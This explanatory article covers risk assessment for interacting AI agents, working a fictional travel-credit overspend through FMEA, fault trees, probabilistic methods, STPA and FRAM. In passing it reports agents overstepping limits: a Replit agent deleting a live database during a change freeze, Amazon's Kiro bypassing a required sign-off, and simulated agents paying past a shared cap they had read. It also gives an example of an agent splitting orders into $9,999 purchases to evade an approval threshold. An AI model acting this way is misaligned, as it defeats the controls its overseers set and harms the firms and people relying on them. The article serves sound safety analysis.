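# Risk assessment for AI agents whose harms arise from interaction

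## What harm from interaction is and what a risk assessment does

AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal over several steps, with limited human direction. Most run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and companies use them to write software, answer customers and process documents. A company can test each of its agents, find nothing wrong, and still suffer a loss from the way the agents, their users and its own rules affect one another. Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong, how likely and how severe it would be, and whether that is acceptable. Harm from interaction makes this harder because there may be no faulty part to find.

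Suppose a travel firm has three customer-service agents, one each for bookings, the loyalty scheme and complaints. Each agent may credit a customer up to $100 without approval, but the firm's limit is $150 per case. A customer with a cancelled flight contacts all three, and each grants $80. The customer receives $240, $90 over the firm's limit, although no agent has exceeded its own. All three credits appear on the customer's account, but no agent has the job of adding them up.

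The firm and its figures are fictitious, but the pattern comes from a simulation in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, October 2026). The simulated company's service agents could each pay a customer up to $20, under a shared cap of $40 per quarter. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already used up the cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. A service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15, bringing it to $65.

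The travel firm's three agents can each grant up to $100 in credit, so together they can grant up to $300, but the firm needs the total to stay at or below $150. The individual limits would guarantee that total only if each were $50 or less, and then no agent could grant the $80 that a single complaint may well deserve.

### Agents, hazards and risks

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include any AI system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts towards goals its user has specified, and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government. They count a system as an agent only if it works in a loop,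 repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. They need not exchange messages. Reid and colleagues count a shared set of files as a link, and by that standard the travel firm's agents form a multi-agent system because they share the customer's account.

A common starting point for defining harm, hazard and risk is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write product-safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

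These definitions work better for a product such as a kettle than for a travel firm. Neither $90 of overspending nor the wrongful refusal of a welfare claim is obviously damage to property. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard usually known as ISO 31000, defines risk much more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The overspend counts under this definition because the firm missed an objective. But what counts depends on whose objectives are considered. The customer with $240 has no complaint, and a firm that looks only at its own objectives can overlook people outside it. This is one reason ISO asks organisations to consider stakeholders' views when they decide what risk to accept. For AI agents, harm must include financial loss and unfair treatment as well as injury.

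The hazard at the travel firm is that three agents have separate permissions to draw on one budget. In STPA, a method of hazard analysis from systems engineering, "hazard" means only a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts using STPA would instead write the hazard as "credits on one case exceed $150".

### The three stages

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. At the travel firm, somebody has to notice that three permissions are subject to the same limit. This is easy to miss, because a manager who reviews only the loyalty agent sees an $80 credit within a $100 limit and moves on.

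In the analysis step, the assessor tries to understand a risk and, where possible, its level. Analysis covers likelihood, consequences and the effectiveness of existing controls, and ISO also lists "complexity and connectivity" among the things to consider. Suppose the firm handles 1,000 cases a month and each agent grants $80 in one case out of ten. If the three decisions were independent, all three agents would pay in about one case a month, for an overspend of $90. (Two payments are already enough to breach the limit, by $10.) But the same cancelled flight gives all three agents a reason to pay. If their decisions coincided completely, the firm would overspend in 100 cases, by a total of $9,000. Each agent pays at the same rate in both calculations, so an analyst also needs to know how often the agents pay in the same case, which separate records for each agent do not show.

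Evaluation is the stage at which the organisation compares the results of the analysis with criteria it has set and decides what to do. It may do nothing further, consider ways to treat the risk, analyse it more, keep its existing controls or reconsider its objectives. A large travel firm might accept a cost of a few thousand dollars a month, but a hospital could not accept three agents each ordering a permitted dose of the same drug for one patient. ISO says the criteria should settle how to account for combinations and sequences of risks. An organisation that skips this has no criterion for judging the travel case.

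ISO 31000 is guidance, and firms cannot be certified to it. ISO last confirmed the text in 2023, and an ISO committee is drafting a third edition.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "evaluation" in AI research usually means a technical test of a model's performance, often on a fixed set of benchmark tasks. Such a test supplies evidence for the analysis stage, but it cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on where and why an organisation deploys the system. The 2025 report therefore stops short of evaluation in ISO's sense. The same team's 2026 report has a section on "evaluation", where the word means assessing whether a system and its agents are fit for purpose.

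### Who interacts with whom

Agents can cause harm by misunderstanding each other. Reid and colleagues imagine a city power cut in which one agent manages the grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it has stopped deteriorating but is still fragile. The announcement agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and invites residents to use power as normal. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

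That case is hypothetical, and in mid-2026 few organisations had connected their agents this way. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies for their 2026 report, they found many agents but little deliberate coordination between them. Coding tools that start several helper agents in parallel were an exception. Agents working for different employees could also interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

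Wang and colleagues collected 695 real incidents involving interaction between an agent and its user from two public databases. In one incident, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent decides how much that is, so the same model can fail differently on the same task in two set-ups. Because the databases hold publicly reported cases, they are a good source of examples but can't reliably show how often such incidents happen.

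A case at Amazon, also in 2025, clearly shows an agent interacting with the organisation that runs it. Wang and colleagues recount how Kiro, one of the company's AI agents, was working on a bug with the high-level permissions of an engineer. It changed a live system without the sign-off from two people that such changes required, and a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. In both incidents the agent was partly at fault, since Replit's acted against an explicit instruction and Kiro bypassed a control. The interaction matters because the access rights, the sign-off and the timing of human checks helped determine how far the damage went.

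The fourth kind involves many agents and a market or a public institution. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes scenarios of both. In an electricity grid with constantly changing prices, agents that buy power for homes and businesses may herd. Each responds sensibly to a low price, but they all buy at once and the surge in demand strains the grid. They may also collude tacitly, keeping prices up without any agreement. In the welfare scenario, agents act for the authorities and for citizens. Their separate assessments of people could feed into one another until they amount to a social score that is hard to contest and was never formally introduced.

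### What "emergent" means

Writers often call these harms emergent, meaning that they belong to the whole system and not to any single part. At the travel firm, for example, no single agent granted $240. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes emergent behaviour as arising from "individually compliant components", which fits the firm's case. It also describes smart-grid and welfare scenarios whose outcomes nobody could predict from the individual agents' behaviour. That is a stronger claim, and it does not hold for all emergent harm. Anyone who compares the three agents' limits with the firm's limit can predict the overspend.

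People also use the word for three situations that have different causes and need different remedies.

Sometimes one agent makes an error and the error spreads. Reid and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The damage is far larger than the original error, but the error can be traced to the forecasting agent, and a good enough test of that agent might have caught it. If one agent invents a figure and another passes it on word for word, with its source and caveats intact, Ma and colleagues class the case as a single agent's failure that was passed on, not as an interaction failure. It becomes an interaction failure when the handover adds something that leads to harm,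 for example when a form records the invented figure as verified.

Copies of one model can also share an error. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse, one of six failure modes they list for multi-agent systems. They imagine a bank that detects fraud with five variants of the same base model. Fraudsters find a form of words that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that the payment is legitimate. If each agent missed one fraud in ten, five independent agents would all miss the same one about once in 100,000, but five with an identical blind spot would all miss it one time in ten. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats monoculture as a source of risk that diversification cannot remove, since one shock hits every exposed agent at the same moment. This harm can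 occur even if the agents never communicate, because it comes from people relying on them as checks on one another.

The third kind of harm involves no error in any part, and it is the hardest of the three to define. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer has one agent whose target is to keep products in stock and another whose target is to limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent responds by marking everything as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and runs out of some products. An auditor might well call the $9,999 orders a fault, in which case the example would not be harm without error.

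The travel firm is a clearer case, although someone there did make an error by setting three limits of $100 under a cap of $150. That error is in the firm's rules rather than in the agents, so a test of any one agent would not find it. The simulated run that reached $65 is harder to classify because the last two agents had read the running total before they paid. Ma and colleagues call this informed noncompliance, but still count the run as an interaction failure because the cap was exceeded only because payments accumulated across several roles. An agent that exceeds its own limit is an isolated violation. Under their four-part test, an investigator must identify the point of interaction, show how it contributed, show that the organisation's rule was broken by the end, and cite the recorded steps that connect these.

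### Four things to assess

Whether an assessor finds an error therefore depends on what the assessor examines. An assessor may examine a product, meaning an agent or a set of agents that a supplier sells together, and ask how each component can fail and what would follow. The travel firm's three agents would pass unless the assessor treated them as one product and tested the total.

The control structure is the arrangement of commands, limits and feedback around the agents, including the people who supervise them. The assessor examines it by asking which actions would be unsafe in which circumstances, and what exists to prevent them. At the travel firm, the assessor soon finds that nobody keeps a running total.

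An assessor of the organisation examines staffing, incentives, deadlines and lines of responsibility to judge whether the firm's way of working makes accidents likely and whether anyone would notice the early signs. For example, managers of the complaints desk might earn a bonus for every case closed within the hour.

The widest unit of assessment is the whole population of agents and people, regardless of who owns the agents. An assessment at this level examines what happens when many of them respond to one another. By 2026, Reid and colleagues had observed that consumers' own agents were starting to use companies' services. A few thousand of these agents might discover that they can get the most money for a cancelled flight by claiming at three different desks.

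## Assessing the product: failure modes, fault trees and probabilities

Suppose the travel firm bought its three agents from one supplier. An assessor who treats them as a product can question the supplier, check the agents against their stated purpose and test for faults. If the complaints agent credits a passenger whose flight left on time, the supplier can reproduce the fault, fix it and send the fix to every firm that uses the agent. Without the supplier's fix, each firm would have to find the fault itself, usually with less access to the software.

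Reid and colleagues imagine a fault that a maker could fix cheaply even though the damage extends beyond one company. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the agent bargains with a seller's agent for several days. During the negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, but the maker could have prevented the problem by having the agent confirm its authority just before committing.

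Assessors can also run the same test many times on a product and its rivals. Ma and colleagues ran their simulated customer-service workflow six times on each of ten models. The agents broke the shared cap in 47 of the 60 runs, including two of the six with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the lowest count, and all six with several other models. Buyers can use such figures with some care, because six runs per model is a small sample and no model was the safest on all five risks tested.

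Product assessment also makes it clear who has to act. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that EU rules make risk assessment mandatory for most industrial uses of robots. How far the EU AI Act and product liability law put similar duties on the makers of agents is a separate legal question. The approach also has a track record in nuclear power and aviation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that modelling the paths from hazard to harm is part of the reason those industries became so much safer. The industries also improved their designs, training and supervision.

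### How engineers assess a machine

The model for this kind of assessment is ISO 12100, the general international standard for designing safe machinery. The designer of a metal-stamping press, for example, first sets the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will operate it, how much space it needs, how long it will last and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the press's life, including cleaning and repair.

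For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. The probability depends on how often people are near the danger, how often the dangerous event happens and whether a person could get out of the way. Then the designer judges whether the risk is low enough.

If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order. The best remedy is a design change that removes the hazard. If that is impossible, the designer adds guards or protective devices. For example, a press can have two buttons that the operator must push together, which keeps both hands clear. Warnings and instructions come last and address any remaining risk. The designer then repeats the assessment, because a new guard can create a new hazard.

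The same order makes sense for the complaints agent. The supplier could design the agent to propose credits without paying them, make the payment software reject any credit above $100, or advise buyers in the manual to watch the total for each customer. Advice in the manual is the weakest remedy, but the manual may be the only place where the supplier can deal with the firm's limit of $150 per case, since every buyer will have a different limit.

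*Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* points out that ISO 12100 and similar standards lack guidance for intelligent robots and for robots that work alongside people. A press repeats one motion, so its designer can list the places where a hand might be. Such a list is harder to make for an AI agent, which chooses its next step from what it has just read.

### One row for each failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to search for hazards. The analyst works from the bottom up, listing the ways each component can fail, one component at a time, along with the effect, cause and existing checks for each failure mode. The analyst then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection, where 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss it. The product of the three scores is the risk priority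 number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

One failure mode for the complaints agent is paying a credit for a flight that left on time. The firm loses up to $100, so the analyst might score severity at 3. The agent occasionally misreads flight records, so occurrence is 4. Staff review only a sample of credits before payment, so detection is 6. The risk priority number is 3 × 4 × 6 = 72. If the supplier makes the agent check the airport's departure records before it pays, occurrence might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 36.

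The number helps rank rows, but it does not measure loss. A failure that could kill someone would score 10 for severity, but if it were rare and easy to detect (2 for each), its number would be 40. That is lower than the number for a mistaken $100 credit, so analysts need a separate rule for very severe failures.

An $80 credit for a cancelled flight does not appear in this table, because granting such credits is the agent's job. The same is true of the bookings agent and the loyalty agent. An analyst could complete a correct table for each agent without recording the $240 total.

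More accurate checks on single credits would not help. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem can arise with only one agent, which breaks a daily limit of $250 by making three permitted purchases of $90. Checking each purchase separately misses the violation because no single purchase contains the total.

An analyst can catch the overspend by adding a row for the whole workflow. The scores below are invented, like the firm.

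| | Complaints agent | Whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Settle complaints | Keep the credits on each case within the firm's limit |
| Failure mode | Credits a passenger whose flight left on time | Credits on one case exceed $150 |
| Effect | Firm loses up to $100 | Firm pays up to $300 on one case |
| Cause | Agent misreads the flight record | Three agents draw on one limit and none adds up the total |
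| Existing check | Staff review a sample before payment | None |
| Severity | 3 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 8 |
| Detection | 6 | 10 |
| Risk priority number | 72 | 320 |

The overspend now has the higher priority. Showing the agents a running total might not be enough, since some of Ma and colleagues' simulated agents read it and paid anyway. Software that blocks the payment is more reliable. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. On most days the agents buy independently and stay well within the limit. When one event prompts them all to buy at once, separate checks on each order let them exceed the limit by a factor of 2.4. A shared ledger prevents this by charging every order to one account and rejecting any order that would push the total over the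 limit.

Ma and colleagues tested a repair of this sort. One AI agent examined the records of failed runs and identified what had to change, another rewrote the workflow's controls, and a third reviewed the changes. In 20 new runs of the repaired customer-service workflow, payments never exceeded the cap. The new runs used only one model, and zero failures in 20 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. But the result supports treating the workflow as the product, because its maker can then repair and retest it like any other product.

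A check can also fail because it runs too early. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a firm must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. An agent finds $210,000 of losses, and the account correctly passes the check. Another document then adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run, so the firm issues a quote without a referral. Moving the check to the end would fix this case, but not a workflow with several limits on quantities that become final at different steps.

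The column for causes can be the hardest to fill in. Kurady and colleagues describe another insurance workflow, in which a human must review any case with three or more exceptions to the guidelines. A case starts with four. One agent merges two of them, leaving three, so the case would still go to a human. Another agent then reclassifies one as minor, leaving two, and the case goes through automatically. An analyst would blame whichever agent acted second, although both judgements were defensible. If the agents had worked in the opposite order, the merger would have taken the case below three. These examples are worked illustrations, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

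Some experimental evidence suggests that the unit of analysis affects which failures people find. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used an adapted form of FMEA to sort the faults of an early-stage AI auditing system. They ran the system 220 times on 120 sets of documents, some of which contained planted errors. Monitors that compared documents within one run produced thousands of findings, all of low severity. Monitors that compared separate runs produced far fewer findings but rated 24% of them critical. Another monitor, which checked how the system's parts fitted together, found the same gap in every run.

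The planted errors made no visible difference to any of this because faults in the connections between parts masked their effects. Boston and colleagues conclude that a team should look for connection faults first and errors in individual tasks later. Their evidence comes from a single system that they already knew was badly connected, so it may not apply to a mature one.

### Working back from the unwanted event

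Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction from FMEA, starting with one unwanted event and tracing the combinations of events that could cause it. In the diagram, an OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

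At the travel firm, the event at the top of the fault tree would be "credits on one case exceed $150". Two credits of $80 are enough, so an OR gate connects three pairs of agents, each with its own AND gate: bookings and loyalty, bookings and complaints, and loyalty and complaints. If each agent pays in one case out of ten, and the decisions are independent, at least two agents pay in 2.8% of cases, or 28 of the firm's 1,000 cases a month. The analyst finds the overspend even though no event at the bottom of the tree is a fault, because the search began from the firm's limit.

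Independence is a risky assumption. The bank's five fraud detectors shared an entire blind spot, but even a partial overlap matters. Suppose the firm uses three AI checkers to look for errors in its credit decisions, and each misses 5% of errors. An error gets through only if all three miss it, which calls for an AND gate. If the checkers are independent, the probability is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

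That is one error in 8,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from one shared cause, such as a phrase that all three misread because they run on the same model. The shared cause defeats all of them at once for 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of errors. Each checker also misses another 4% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide for 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0064% of errors. The probability that all three miss an error is therefore about

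0.01 + 0.000064 = 0.010064, or roughly 1%.

About one error in 100 now gets through, some 80 times more than before, although each checker is as accurate as it was. Adding a fourth checker of the same kind would cut the failure rate by a factor of twenty if the checkers were independent, but with the shared cause the rate would stay at about 1%.

So a fault tree can represent dependence. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and draw the shared cause as a separate event, joined by an OR gate to the three independent misses. But an analyst who does not know that the three checkers run on the same model will draw the first tree, and the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

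The firm can test for this dependence by planting 10,000 errors and giving every one to all three checkers. It should expect all three to miss one or two of the errors if the checkers fail independently, and about 100 if the shared cause is present. The firm would learn that the failures are dependent but not why, and it would miss the dependence if the planted errors did not include the phrase that the checkers misread. Touzet and colleagues report that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect dependencies of this kind.

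### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines such trees into an overall estimate of how likely and how severe harm would be. Nuclear engineers use it to calculate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. In aviation, the strictest requirement is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why traditional probabilistic risk assessment is difficult to apply to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures. This does not work for a neural network, because it does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change when the developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways nobody has recorded.

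Their framework therefore starts from what they call the aspects of a system. These are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (roughly, the tools, access and settings that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor goes through the aspects and writes scenarios for each, including harms that come from the system doing something well. Each scenario is a chain of steps, and the assessor estimates how likely each step is, given the ones before it:

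P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If the three steps in a scenario have probabilities of one in two, one in ten and one in a hundred, the scenario has a probability of one in 2,000. Test results can help the assessor estimate the probability of a single step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, the assessor can use that as partial evidence for the step in which somebody evades the filter.

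The assessor chooses bands for likelihood and severity, so they don't have to defend a precise figure. Likelihood has nine bands, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and severity has six, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level found for each group of aspects. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.

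In the framework's more thorough versions, the assessor asks whether pairs of aspects are more dangerous together. Wisakanto and colleagues also give an example with three aspects, in which reasoning ability, knowledge of computer security and privileged access could allow an attack that no two of them would. However, these are all aspects of one system. The assessor can also apply "propagation operators", which describe how harm spreads. One is correlation, as when many hospitals adopt similar models and the same group of patients gets worse diagnoses everywhere. Another is accrual, in which small harms add up.

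The framework includes interactions between systems as a source of hazards. But Wisakanto and colleagues leave modelling correlated failures across several AI systems to future research, and call this the most crucial gap in how assessors quantify uncertainty. An assessor at the travel firm could treat the three agents as one system and write a scenario in which their credits add up. If the firm commissions three separate assessments, perhaps nobody will write that scenario. The report card would not show the omission, because it gives the highest risk level and does not add up the lower ones.

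In 2025 the framework was an early version of a spreadsheet that users had only begun to test, and its developers had not yet published full case studies. They accept that its estimates depend on judgement and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. People also disagree about whether anyone can meaningfully assign probabilities to unprecedented AI risks.

For some risks the firm can avoid the question. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, among them nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. A payment system that cannot pay more than $150 on a case provides such a guarantee. Touzet and colleagues add that guarantees are hard to obtain for AI models themselves, because nobody fully understands how the models work. This is a good reason to put the limit in ordinary software outside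 the model.

### Building the system's risk from its parts

If a supplier has already assessed each agent, compositional risk assessment is meant to calculate the risk of the whole system from those results. This approach works for some systems.

If three agents work in sequence and each has a 1% chance of causing a large loss, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most 3%, however strongly their failures depend on one another. This is the union bound. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) use it to choose the safest team of agents for a job. They represent the job as a network in which each link is an agent and each path is a possible team. Their algorithm searches for the path with the lowest value-at-risk, the loss that a team will exceed only with some small, chosen probability. The algorithm worked well on tasks resembling video games.

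The union bound holds even if the analyst knows nothing about dependence, so it is more robust than multiplying the miss rates of three checkers. But it covers only losses that somebody can attribute to a particular agent. If the travel firm's software enforces each agent's limit, none of the three agents can exceed its own, so the bound is zero even if they cause a loss together.

*CENTRY* (2026) has a formula with a place for what is missing:

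total risk ≤ sum of the component risks + ε,

where ε is an allowance for interaction. If the components stay within their combined risk budget, the total stays within that budget plus ε, with a probability that the analyst can choose. At the travel firm the component risks are zero, so the entire overspend of $90 has to go into ε. *CENTRY* includes the warning that analysts of complex systems may have to estimate ε instead of assuming that it is small. The inequality itself gives them no way to do so.

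In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, try to find interaction effects by experiment. They build up a system's risk from the risks of its components and try to allow for the ways these amplify one another. They note that a harmless quirk in a model can become dangerous once the model is part of a larger workflow. To find such cases, they place an attacking agent inside the workflow, where it can plant misleading documents or corrupt the messages between components, and use another agent to score what happens. Their design also includes a "global" safety agent that would monitor the state of the whole system and enforce the organisation's policies. This agent could detect three credits on one case, but the team leaves it for future work.

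In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) score each path by which a failure can spread through a system. They multiply how often the threat occurs, how easily it can reach and exploit the system, how severe the outcome is and how far the damage spreads, then divide by how effective the controls are. They measure effectiveness by comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without the controls. In a simulation of a warehouse robot with a corrupted sensor, the controls reduced that probability from about 77% to 51% within three-quarters of a second. The robot's final score was 2,563,283, which has no units and is useful only for comparison with other scores.

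Karim and colleagues prove what they call a composition theorem, which guarantees that every valid failure path has a well-defined score, so an analyst can compare a robot with a banking agent. The theorem applies to only one path at a time, and every path must begin with a recognised type of failure, such as corrupted data, a delay or an omission. A path therefore can't begin with an $80 credit that the agent had permission to grant.

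### What the approach assumes

All of these methods need a fixed boundary around what is being assessed. The travel firm's overspend is visible if the boundary includes all three agents and the customer's account. If the firm had bought each agent from a different supplier, no supplier's product would include the shared limit. Some agents make the boundary harder to draw. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes chains of delegation in which an agent selects sub-agents at runtime, so the original assessment could not have covered them.

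The methods also require a known purpose, because a failure is a departure from what the product is supposed to do. The designer of a press knows that it is meant to stamp metal, but an AI assistant's purpose can be less clear. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant to "plan my day efficiently", and it cancels a doctor's appointment to leave more time for work. The user could reasonably call this a fault, even though the maker could reasonably say that the assistant did as it was told.

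Finally, the analyst must be able to list the failures in advance. The list can grow with experience, as it has in aviation, but it tends to lag behind a product that changes with every update. For example, none of the 20 new runs of Ma and colleagues' repaired workflow exceeded the cap, which was the failure they had set out to remove. Their auditing agent still reported other problems in nine of those runs.

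## Assessing the control structure: STAMP, STPA and FRAM

A list of failures leaves out accidents in which nothing fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. Both the devices and the ferries worked, but the service could not resume until enough tow trucks arrived.

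In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2003), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, presented her theory of accidents, which covers such cases. The theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system. A system is safe while its behaviour stays within certain limits, called safety constraints. Accidents happen when nothing enforces these constraints, whether or not a part has broken.

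For example, if every airline chose its own flight times and routes, too many planes might try to land at Chicago at 5 pm, and they could collide even if every plane worked properly and every pilot was skilled. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. That distance is a relation between planes, so inspecting them one at a time cannot show that the airspace is safe.

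Leveson and Thomas argue that FMEA and fault trees depend on dividing a system into parts, which works only under certain conditions. For instance, the parts must behave the same way alone as together, and examining their interactions in pairs must be enough. Examining pairs would not always be enough at the travel firm. If its three agents each granted a $60 credit, any two credits would total $120, which is within the $150 limit, but all three would total $180.

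### The control loop

In STAMP, a controller is anything that makes decisions to keep something else, the controlled process, within limits. It can be a person, a program or an organisation. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. The controller uses feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the process's current state, and chooses its next action based on that model. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

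A controller with a wrong process model can cause an accident even when it follows its rules correctly. Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, this way. The controller was the landing software, which had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground. It relied on feedback from sensors in the legs. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors reported a touchdown, and the software's process model changed to "on the ground". The software then shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Its written requirements had not mentioned these false signals.

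### STPA on the travel-credit case

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a STAMP-based method for finding hazards. Leveson and Thomas maintain that it finds everything the older methods find and more. An analyst can apply its four steps to the travel firm.

The analyst begins with the purpose of the analysis. The loss to prevent is money that the firm pays out beyond its policy. The hazard is that credits on one case exceed $150. The firm might cancel the excess in time to avoid a loss, but in the worst case the customer has already spent it. Reversing the hazard gives the system-wide constraint that credits on one case must not exceed $150.

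Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in the hazard. An analyst who wrote "the complaints agent pays too much" would probably spend the rest of the analysis on that agent. They also count anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss, so a fuller analysis would include underpaying a customer.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The owner of the credit policy is at the top. This manager sets the limits and receives a monthly spending report. A case supervisor is on the next level and can freeze a case or cancel a credit, and sees the credits on a case after opening it. The three agents are side by side below the supervisor. Each can add credit to the customer's account, which is the controlled process, and receives the customer's message, the flight record and confirmation of its own payments.

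The diagram already shows a weakness. Three controllers act on one account. The account lists all their credits, but the firm's software does not pass that list to the agents. Leveson and Thomas note that controllers working in parallel can act quickly but may each assume that another is dealing with a problem.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is given, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Leveson and Thomas state that these four types cover every possibility. The travel firm has at least one of each:

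| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The policy owner does not set a combined limit for the agents when several of them can pay on one case. |
| Given | The complaints agent grants $80 when the case already holds $80 in credits. |
| Wrong time | The supervisor freezes the case too late, after two agents have paid $80 each. |
| Wrong duration | The supervisor lifts a freeze too soon, when one agent has paid $80 and another still has an $80 claim open. |

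Every entry includes the context that makes the action unsafe. An $80 credit had no row in the complaints agent's FMEA table, but it appears here because the analyst asks when a normal command would be dangerous. The analyst can then turn each entry into a rule. For instance, the complaints agent must not grant an $80 credit if the case already holds more than $70.

The analyst lists these actions even if the firm has safeguards against them, because STPA is a worst-case method and a safeguard may fail when it is needed.

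The fourth step is to find out why an unsafe control action might happen. When the complaints agent issues its $80 credit, it has not broken down, and no other controller has told it to pay twice. Its instructions do not mention other credits, but adding a sentence about them would achieve little, because the agent cannot find out about them. Its process model is wrong, since it shows no credits on a case that already has $80 in credits.

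According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model may be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late or missing, or because the controller misreads or ignores it. At the travel firm the feedback is missing, since no agent sees the others' grants. The remedy depends on the cause, because more feedback would not have stopped the simulated agents that read the running total and paid anyway.

A safe command can also go wrong on its way to the process. Suppose the bookings agent correctly grants $80 on an empty case, but the payment software loses its connection, retries and credits the customer twice, for a total of $160.

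Showing every agent the current total would help, but two agents that looked at the same moment would both see $0 and could each pay $80. The analysis therefore leads to the requirement that a shared record must reserve each credit before an agent grants it, and must refuse any reservation that would take the case above $150.

If the bookings agent reserves $80, the record has $70 left. If the loyalty agent then tries to reserve another $80, the attempt fails, and the agent can either reserve $70 or refer the customer to the supervisor. The record must handle requests one at a time and allow only one payment for each reservation. Unused reservations must also expire, because otherwise an agent that reserved $80 and then rejected the claim could block a credit the customer deserves.

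### FRAM and ordinary variation

The supervisor and the agents may do their jobs well but slightly differently from day to day. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to study how such differences combine. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and FRAM to study AI developers. They used STPA to look for control actions that could be unsafe, and FRAM to look for ways that normal variation could cause harm even if every control worked as designed.

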